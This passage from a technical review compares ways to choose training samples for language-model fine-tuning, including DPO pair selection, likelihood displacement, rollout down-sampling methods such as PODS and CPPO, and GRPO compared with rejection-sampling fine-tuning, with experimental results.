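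Of the methods compared, BoNBoN gave the best trade-off between win rate against the reference model and unintended change, measured by KL divergence and average answer length. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only at settings that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these length changes well, so it can fail to show a change that readers would notice at once.

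The calculated gap also worked well in practice. Other values either lowered the win rate substantially or changed response length much more. Training on best-and-worst pairs from the model's own samples worked substantially better than training on the datasets' original pairs.

### How bad should the rejected answer be?

A larger group of samples makes the best one better and the worst one worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether both changes help. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on conversations, and also used two models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions. For each prompt they drew between 5 and 200 samples, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-reward samples. They evaluated the trained models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, mainly by win rate corrected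 for answer length.

Using more samples did not reliably improve results. The Llama base model's results fluctuated, and the Mistral instruction model improved slightly before declining. The Llama instruction model scored 45.23% with 5 samples, 46.88% with 20 and 42.98% with 60. In an extension to 400 samples, it scored 42.01%.

To find out which end of the ranking was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked seven of the 200 sampled answers to each prompt: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those with rewards closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairs of positions, which produced 84 trained models.

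The best results usually came from choosing the answer at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ. For the Llama instruction model, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples. Pairs with similar rewards did badly, and choosing μ + 2σ over μ + σ gave a win rate of 34.63%. Even so, no kind of pair left a model worse than it was before DPO.

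The extension to 400 samples shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the Llama instruction model's length-controlled win rates:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest reward | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

When the chosen answer was the one with the highest reward, the win rate was about the same whether the rejected answer was average or two standard deviations below average. The win rate dropped when the rejected answer's reward was close to the chosen answer's, and also when the rejected answer was the worst of 400.

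Xiao and colleagues tracked the training loss for six kinds of answer pair. Pairing the highest- and lowest-reward answers produced the lowest loss, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They argue that the reward gap between these extremes grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), so the DPO loss flattens out and training starts to fit statistical outliers.

This argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss uses the policy's log-probabilities and does not depend on the size of the rewards. A low training loss may also mean only that the pairs are easy to tell apart. The worst of several hundred answers may be broken or off topic, and learning to avoid such an answer would teach the model little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

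The remedy is to use the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, within the range that gave good results. With this rule, win rates rose steadily as n increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in the Llama instruction model after 100. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

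The size of the gain is less certain than the pattern. Xiao and colleagues also list a 48.2% result from an earlier project, which trained the same Llama model on ordinary best-and-worst pairs from five samples. Their own 48.18% only matches that result, and the best comparable result from 400 samples, 50.71%, is 2.5 points higher. On 805 questions, a simple win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The drop of about 7 points from rejecting the worst of 400 samples instead of the answer at μ − 2σ is harder to explain by chance.

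#### The chosen answer matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that developers should focus mainly on the preferred answer in each pair. They gave each prompt five answers of different quality, taken from existing datasets and other models, and ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They averaged most results over three training runs. On the larger dataset, with 41,633 prompts, the length-controlled win rates were as follows:

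| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with about 3 for the rejected answer. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and replaced the rejected ones with worse ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

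They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers come from independent distributions, π_w and π_l:

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

Training with two different sets of rejected answers produces similar policies if the sets differ only in regions where chosen answers are rare. So once the rejected answers are clearly different from the chosen ones, making them worse may change the policy little.

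Pan and colleagues also fixed the chosen answers and drew each rejected answer at random from the current policy. DPO then did little better than fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, with a win rate of 37.6% compared with 35.8%. The downward pushes on random samples from the policy nearly cancel when β is small. This reasoning does not apply to a best-and-worst update, because the lowest-reward sample is not a random one.

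Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning result seems to conflict with that of Gui and colleagues, who gained little from fine-tuning on the best answers alone. A likely reason is that Gui and colleagues trained the model on its own samples, while Pan and colleagues used answers from other models, so there was much more to gain from imitation. Imitating those answers raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%.

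The two studies of pair selection mostly agree. Xiao and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answer helped when the rejected answer was suitable, and that a wide range of rejected answers worked about equally well. Pan and colleagues had only five answers per prompt, so they did not test rejected answers nearly as bad as the worst of 400.

### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

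The loss allows both answers to become less likely, and in practice they often do. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. This does little harm if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same word with different capitalization. The paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

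They demonstrated the effect with single-token answers to a single prompt. In one test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, while "Yes" became more likely.

This happens because answers share parameters. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and has another vector for each token. A token's logit, the score that determines its probability, is the inner product of the two. Suppose that the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes", and that training changes only the hidden vector. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is (0, 1). A step of length 1 has these effects:

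| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never (rejected) | −1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "No" and "Never" are so similar that the difference between them contains almost nothing specific to "No", and it happens to point towards "Yes".

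For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). The score is ⟨S₊, S₋⟩ − ‖S₊‖², where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. When they trained on sets of 512 pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

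#### When both answers are refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per prompt and ranked refusals higher, using a reward model to break ties. This amounts to selecting the best and worst answers from a group of two. The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

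DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen answer, as BoNBoN does, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more.

A larger group might contain more distinct answers, but picking the best and worst samples cannot add a difference that the group lacks. If all the samples are refusals, the best and worst are both refusals, yet standardizing their rewards gives the pair full weight.

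#### Displacement is not inevitable

Under the best-of-8 target, the winning answer's log-probability should rise by 1.20 on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that DPO must lower the chosen answer's probability. The argument uses the average change in log-probability over answers from the reference policy, which equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) and is never positive. That average applies to typical answers, not to the unusually good ones that best-of-n selection picks.

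In experiments, displacement also depended on the data and the model. Tajwar and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers both lost probability when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset that paired answers from models of different ability, the chosen answers gained probability. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to paired answers that differed more from each other. In their toy problem, the chosen answers gained probability when there were few prompts but could lose it when there were many.

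### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identified a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer can move probability to whichever answer was already the most likely, even from answers that were not used in training.

It follows from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Lowering log p(y) by gradient descent lowers y's logit in proportion to 1 − p(y) and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's own probability. The most likely answer therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows one step of size 1 for four possible answers with independent logits:

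| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.037, but A's probability rises by 0.108. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, instead raises the probability of all the others.

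If C and D were the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO pair, the side effects on A and B's logits would cancel, and C's probability would rise to 0.24. In long answers, the side effects no longer cancel this way. After the first token where two answers differ, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes apply to different distributions.

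In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the squeezing effect in a small three-class classifier. They first trained it to prefer class 0, then pushed down the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained.

The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the effect therefore grows during DPO on fixed pairs, because training keeps making the rejected answers less likely. This helps explain the finding in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that running DPO for too long on such pairs makes even the desired answers less likely. DPO's shrinking σ factor should limit the damage, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and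 text, finds that it often doesn't shrink enough for rejected answers that are already easy to tell from the desired ones.

Squeezing might also explain why the worst of several hundred samples makes a poor rejected answer. If the lowest-reward answers are unusually improbable, lowering their probability further would mainly strengthen what the model already tends to produce. Testing this would require comparing the probabilities of the rejected answers as well as their rewards.

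Most proposed remedies weaken or reshape the downward push on the rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes using prior knowledge to soften that push. Luo and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at slightly shifted parameters to avoid directions where the loss curves steeply. Shifting only the model's output layer adds almost no computation. In tests on two language models, the method raised the probability of chosen answers and stopped the most likely answers from becoming even more likely. The output-layer version also improved DPO's results on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

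*SPS* (2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and argues that penalizing low-probability answers concentrates the policy on its most likely answer. Updating on a full group can therefore cause the same problem as updating on a pair. Sampling from the current policy offers some protection, because answers that have become very unlikely rarely appear in new groups, and training then stops pushing them down.

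## What changes when the middle of the group is dropped?

A training program can also keep several rollouts from each end of the ranking and drop the ones in between. Each update then takes less compute, and rare outcomes, such as one correct answer among 64 attempts, have more influence. But dropping the middle discards information when rewards have more than two levels.

### How PODS selects rollouts

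*Not All Rollouts are Useful* introduced the main method of this kind, PODS (policy optimization with down-sampling). For each prompt, PODS does the following:

1. Sample n rollouts and score them.
2. Keep the m rollouts whose rewards have the greatest variance.
3. Recompute the advantages, using the mean and standard deviation of the kept rewards only.
4. Update the policy with GRPO on those m rollouts.

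The motive for dropping samples is that a GPU can generate many answers (rollouts) at once but needs far more memory to compute gradients for them. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, raising the number of rollouts per GPU from 8 to 512 cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, but updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU.

The program doesn't have to try every possible subset, because the k highest rewards and the m − k lowest always give the greatest variance, for some value of k. To see why, suppose that a subset contains a reward r on one side of its mean μ but leaves out a reward r′ that lies further out on the same side. Swapping r for r′ changes the variance by

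(1/m) · (r′ − r) · [(r′ + r) − (μ′ + μ)]

where μ′ is the mean after the swap. If r and r′ lie below the mean, neither factor is positive. If they lie above it, neither is negative. Either way, the swap cannot lower the variance, and repeating such swaps leads to a subset with only the two ends of the ranking. The program therefore sorts the rewards and compares the m + 1 possible values of k.

In the example with eight rewards and m = 4, the best choice is k = 2, which keeps 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Their variance is 0.100, compared with 0.087 for k = 1 or k = 3. GRPO averages over the rollouts it trains on, so each rollout's weight in the update is its advantage divided by the number of those rollouts.

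| Reward | Advantage, all eight | Pull, all eight | Advantage, four kept | Pull, four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.75 | −0.22 | −1.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.87 | −0.11 | −0.63 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.44 | −0.05 | – | – |
| 0.5 (two rollouts) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.6 | +0.44 | +0.05 | – | – |
| 0.7 | +0.87 | +0.11 | +0.63 | +0.16 |
| 0.9 | +1.75 | +0.22 | +1.26 | +0.32 |

The top answer's advantage falls because the kept rewards are more spread out, but its influence on the update grows because fewer rollouts share it. The four dropped rollouts had only 14% of the total weight, ignoring signs. Dropping a larger fraction of the group discards more of the weight. PODS kept one rollout in four in its main experiments, and if rewards are normally distributed, the middle three quarters of a group carry 48% of the weight.

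### Rare outcomes gain influence

When every reward is 0 or 1, the group has no middle. PODS keeps m/2 correct and m/2 wrong rollouts, or all of the rarer kind if there are fewer than m/2. Each rollout it drops has the same reward as some it keeps.

Selection can still change the size of the update. Bay and Yearick's formula shows that the correct rollouts' combined pull equals the standard deviation of the rewards, and the wrong rollouts' combined pull is equally strong in the other direction. PODS replaces the standard deviation of the full group with that of the subset. With n = 64 and m = 16, this has the following effect:

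| Correct out of 64 | Correct out of 16 kept | Combined pull, full group | Combined pull, subset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.124 | 0.242 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.242 | 0.433 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.331 | 0.500 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.433 | 0.500 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 63 | 15 | 0.124 | 0.242 | 1.95 |

Selection amplifies whichever outcome is rare. A single correct rollout among 63 wrong ones has about twice as much influence after selection, and so does a single wrong rollout among 63 correct ones. An evenly split group produces the same balance as before.

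Hard prompts with rare successes and prompts that are nearly solved may not deserve equal treatment. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a method for dividing a rollout budget between prompts. The method keeps the hard prompts, on the grounds that the model is starting to solve them, and drops the nearly solved ones sooner because the model can learn less from them.

Sampling a large group also makes a rare success more likely to appear. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 16 rollouts has a 22% chance of including a correct answer, and a group of 64 has a 64% chance. PODS always keeps a lone correct answer, whereas choosing 16 of the 64 rollouts at random would keep it only a quarter of the time.

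### How much faster training becomes

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* compared PODS with GRPO in six settings, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice chemistry questions. The speed-up is the time GRPO took to reach 99% of its own peak test accuracy, divided by the time PODS took to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | Model | GPUs | PODS: sampled, kept | GRPO: sampled and used | Speed-up |
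|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 16 | 2.0× |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 8 | 3.0× |
| MATH | Qwen2.5, 3B | 1 | 32, 8 | 16 | 2.0× |
| Chemistry | Qwen2.5, 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 16 | 1.8× |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 3B | 8 | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7× |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 7B | 8 | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7× |

PODS often reached a higher final accuracy as well. But in the single-GPU settings it sampled two to eight times as many rollouts as GRPO, so those results reflect both the larger group and the selection. In the eight-GPU settings, both methods sampled the same number of rollouts, and PODS saved time by computing gradients for only a quarter of them.

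These gains are in wall-clock time and don't come from generating fewer answers. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, points out that selection after generation cannot recover the compute used on discarded rollouts. The benefit should therefore shrink when generating answers takes up most of the training time. In the first setting in the table, PODS worked best with about 64 rollouts per prompt and did worse beyond 128, partly because generation became slower. It still worked well with small subsets until m fell to about 4.

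*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) introduces VIGOR, a method that avoids generating the surplus rollouts. It samples a few rollouts per prompt, then uses the rest of the budget on the prompts whose rewards vary most. The paper proves that, for rewards of +1 and −1, the upper limit on the size of the GRPO gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. According to Gholipour, VIGOR reached its target quality in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts.

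#### The comparison of selection rules

Maximum variance did best in the test of four selection rules, which also used the first setting in the table. Random selection is the most informative control because on average it gives the same update as GRPO with m rollouts. That maximum variance beat it shows that the gain depends on which rollouts are chosen, not just on training on fewer of them.

The result for the highest rewards is weaker evidence against top-only training than it appears, because PODS recomputes the advantages after selection, whichever rule it uses. Keeping the top four rewards in the example, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, gives them advantages of −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. The update then makes the first two answers less likely, although they are average or above average in the full group and a top-only method would imitate or ignore them. If at least m rollouts have the maximum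 reward, the update is zero.

#### Other limits

All six settings used tasks with checkable answers. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* notes that open-ended dialogue may behave differently, and that training on more prompts with fewer rollouts each might bring similar gains. It also describes PODS as off-policy. The current policy generates every rollout, but the kept rollouts are not a representative sample of its output.

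An answer earned one point for being correct, one for following the required format, and up to one more for placing individual tags correctly. The highest- and lowest-reward answers could therefore differ in formatting as well as correctness, especially early in training, and the experiments do not separate the two.

### Recomputing the advantages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning More with Less*, object to the third step of PODS, which standardizes the kept rewards. This step always gives the advantages a variance of 1, however spread out the rewards are, and it estimates them from a small, unrepresentative subset. Their method, D3S (dynamic dual-level down-sampling), computes advantages from the full group and then keeps the subset of rollouts whose advantages have the highest variance. They prove that an upper bound on the size of the gradient rises with this variance.

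A higher limit allows larger steps but doesn't make them better, and a higher learning rate would also enlarge them. In the eight-reward example, both methods keep the same four rollouts in the same proportions. Without recomputation, the pull of the answer with reward 0.9 is 0.44 instead of 0.32.

The difference is greater in lopsided groups. With one correct rollout in 64 and m = 16, keeping the original advantages gives the correct rollout a weight of +0.50 and the 15 wrong ones a combined weight of only −0.12, so the weights no longer sum to zero. The correct rollout has four times the influence it had in the full group, compared with twice if the advantages are recomputed from the 16 kept rollouts.

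*Not All Rollouts are Useful* compared recomputing the advantages with keeping the original ones on GSM8K and found that recomputing worked better. It suggests that keeping the sum of the advantages at zero is essential to the gain. The D3S experiments gave a similar result. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, selection within each group using the original advantages averaged 31.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks, while PODS, which recomputes them, averaged 34.1%. The two rules select the same rollouts when they keep the same number from a group, so recomputation is the most likely cause of the difference.

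D3S has three further parts. It selects across all the prompts in a batch, which removes groups whose rewards are all equal. It trains only on tokens with both a large advantage and high uncertainty about what comes next. It keeps few rollouts and tokens at first, then more as training proceeds. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

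| Model and base method | Base method alone | With PODS | With D3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 29.8% | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSPO | 33.2% | 33.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 32.0% | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSPO | 33.3% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.8% |

PODS raised accuracy by more than 4 points in one of five cases and changed it by half a point or less in the others. Much of D3S's gain on the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO comes from selecting across prompts, which raised accuracy from 31.3% to 34.1% when added to selection within groups.

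The relaxing schedule also matters because, on a set of competition problems, every version of D3S with a fixed amount of selection learned faster than GRPO at first but fell behind it later in training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A speed-up measured at GRPO's peak accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a better model after long training.

### Pruning near-zero advantages

A simpler rule drops the rollouts whose advantages are closest to zero. *CPPO* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to avoid computing probabilities and gradients for answers that would barely affect the update. It computes advantages from the full group and doesn't recompute them after the drop.

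For the eight-reward example, this rule keeps the same four rollouts as PODS. With rewards of 0 and 1, it can keep very different ones, because the rarer outcome always has the larger absolute advantage. If 24 of 64 rollouts are correct and the rule keeps 16, all 16 will be correct. In such cases, the rule trains only on correct answers for hard prompts and only on wrong answers for easy ones.

Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of 16. They kept eight rollouts from each group and compared several ways of choosing them:

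| Rollouts kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 77.05% |
| Advantages furthest from zero | 77.67% |
| Random | 76.98% |
| Highest advantages | 76.83% |
| Advantages closest to zero | 74.23% |
| Lowest advantages | 73.32% |

The first four results are within a point of each other, and the standard error on the 1,319 test problems is about 1.2 points. The experiment shows that the middle is less useful than the extremes, but it doesn't show that dropping the middle works better than dropping rollouts at random.

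Stronger pruning had mixed effects on accuracy. Keeping two rollouts out of 16 raised accuracy on GSM8K to 80.41% and made training 4.89 times faster. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the same setting matched GRPO's 75.20% and was 3.51 times faster, but keeping one rollout lowered accuracy to 72.80%. Part of the speed-up came from filling the freed memory with rollouts from other prompts. With half the rollouts pruned on MATH, training was 1.23 times faster from pruning alone and 1.65 times faster when the memory was also filled.

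#### Correcting the bias

Dropping rollouts because of their rewards changes the average update, so training no longer follows the original objective. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) address this in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* with a method called DPPO. It always keeps rollouts whose absolute advantage is above the group's average. It drops each of the others with a fixed probability and gives more weight to those that remain. If it drops half of them, each remaining one counts twice as much relative to the rollouts it always keeps. On average, the middle then has the same influence as in GRPO.

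Zhu and colleagues trained two models on MATH with groups of five and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. CPPO averaged 31.58% on one model and 31.71% on the other, almost two points below GRPO on each. DPPO averaged 36.80% and 36.87%, more than three points above GRPO.

The CPPO result suggests that its earlier gains don't carry over to every model and group size. The DPPO result is harder to interpret. An unbiased method has the same average update as GRPO, so removing bias can't explain why DPPO does better than GRPO. DPPO also skipped many prompts in these runs. When it pruned only rollouts, at a 50% rate, accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.2 points on MATH and changed by about 0.2 points in either direction on GSM8K.

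Gholipour notes that selecting rollouts can reduce noise in the update but also bias it, and that the trade is worthwhile when the discarded rollouts carry little signal. Selection methods have no shared benchmark, so their reported speed-ups don't show which is best.

### When the middle carries information

The middle matters most when rewards are graded. Lin and colleagues gave up to two points for a correct answer and one for the right format. They regard answers that satisfy only one of these criteria as noise that can mislead the model. But such answers help to separate the two criteria. Consider a group with one answer of each kind:

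| Answer | Format | Reward | Reward minus mean | After dropping the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Right | Bad | 2 | +0.5 | – |
| Wrong | Good | 1 | −0.5 | – |
| Wrong | Bad | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the full group, the weights on right answers add up to +2, and those on well-formatted answers add up to +1. The update therefore favours correctness twice as strongly as formatting, as intended. After selection, both sums are +1.5, because the best and worst answers differ in both correctness and formatting, and the pair doesn't show which matters more. Standardizing the rewards would change the size of these weights but not their ratio.

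The same problem could arise with a reward model that scores helpfulness, accuracy and style together. The best and worst answers may differ in all three, as well as in length. Answers in the middle show how the reward changes when only some of these qualities improve. But the reward differences between middle answers are small and less reliable, so keeping them helps only if the reward model can rank similar answers better than chance.

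*Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save computation without removing the middle. The method groups rollouts by advantage and drops only those whose wording closely matches another rollout at the same advantage level, so every level stays represented. It also samples fewer rollouts when earlier groups contained many near-duplicates. On two geometry datasets with images, training was 2.07 times faster on average, and accuracy on other visual reasoning benchmarks rose by about 1.6%. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a scheduler that uses the gains measured between successive batches to learn which rollouts to keep.

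The highest and lowest scores are also less reliable on open-ended tasks. Many ordinary answers reach a verifier's fixed maximum or minimum score, but a reward model can give extreme scores to a few unusual answers, which a maximum-variance rule will always select. Xiao and colleagues found that the worst of several hundred samples makes a poor rejected answer in DPO, which suggests that selecting such answers could do harm, but the PODS experiments do not test this.

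## Which update performs better on matched data?

In most direct comparisons, full-group training has reached higher accuracy than top-only training, but its lead ranges from less than one percentage point to more than twelve. The lead depends partly on where the top-only method gets its samples. All of these comparisons use tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show which update works better with a reward model.

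### The same prompts, verifier and rollouts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with RFT on the same prompts with the same verifier. Each problem gives a range of integers and the steps for filtering and transforming them, and the answer is one number, such as the median of what remains. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by adjusting only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter).

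There were three sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved at least six times out of eight. The mixed set had about a third each of easy, medium and hard problems. The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved one to seven times out of eight. These are the problems GRPO can learn from, because a group of eight answers to one of them is likely to include both right and wrong answers.

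For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for four or eight passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight new answers to each of eight prompts per step. Both methods sampled 19,200 answers on the easy and mixed sets, but on the curated set RFT sampled only 14,016. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of RFT to avoid a weak baseline, but only one recipe for GRPO, taken almost unchanged from earlier work.

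Before training, Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the predictions and a rule for what would count as an effect. A difference had to exceed twice the standard deviation between random seeds and have the same sign on a second, harder test. The table shows accuracy on the main test of 300 problems, averaged over three seeds. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
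|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

All three differences met the rule, although Chaudhry registered only the curated comparison in advance and added the other two after seeing the test results. GRPO's extra rollouts on the curated set can't explain its lead, since the lead was similar where the rollouts matched. Nor can a lack of training explain RFT's loss, since on the easy prompts it trained on 47.2 million tokens, compared with 12.4 million for GRPO.

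#### Where GRPO gained

Most of GRPO's gain was on hard test problems. On the 100 hard problems, the base model scored 29.0% and the RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO scored 40.7% after training on easy prompts, 58.0% on mixed prompts and 52.7% on curated ones. On the easy test problems, all of these trained models scored between 92% and 97%.

RFT trained on few examples of hard problems. Only 595 of its 7,961 correct answers to the mixed prompts came from the hard third, because the base model rarely solved those problems. GRPO, by contrast, draws eight answers to every prompt regardless of difficulty. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might narrow the gap.

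GRPO made correct answers more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. When Chaudhry sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, 42.5% of the base model's answers were correct, compared with 51–54% for RFT and 70–77% for GRPO. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, however, the base model solved 98.0%, RFT 94.0–96.3% and GRPO 95.7–96.7%. Because the base model already solved nearly every problem, this test could not have shown a large gain. On harder programming problems, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that GRPO had the highest accuracy on a single attempt but fell below the base model at 512 attempts.

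#### Controls and limits

Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the mixed prompts with two rewards that ignored correctness, with one seed each. Random rewards lowered test accuracy to 47.7%, and rewarding any answer in the right format gave 63.7%. With the same seed, rewarding correctness gave 78.7%. GRPO's gain therefore depended on rewarding correctness.

The format reward raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than RFT did. RFT's improvement on that measure may therefore come from learning to finish with a clear answer instead of learning to solve more problems.

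GRPO's answers also grew longer, so more of them reached the limit of 4,352 tokens and scored zero. GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off RFT answer counts as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On the harder test, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from those scores.

A further experiment ran RFT for three rounds on the curated prompts, and the second and third rounds used samples from the newly trained model. This raised accuracy to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Three rounds are also far fewer than GRPO's 300 refreshes.

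### When top-only training uses fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a top-only method that samples from the current policy throughout training. They used a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, and each iteration took 1,024 prompts and sampled four answers to each. Their version of RAFT keeps every correct answer. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping.

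They also tested Reinforce, a simpler full-group method that weights each correct answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, without subtracting the group mean. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO in repeated rounds | 48.8% | – |
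| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO led RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Adding the importance ratio and clipping to RAFT, which turns it into RAFT++, made a bigger difference of 3.8 and 1.7 points. The gain depended on clipping, since training with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT. DPO, the closest of these methods to a best-and-worst update, did worse than both RAFT and RAFT++, which train only on top samples, but it ran on a different codebase.

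RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers.

#### Prompts with no correct answer

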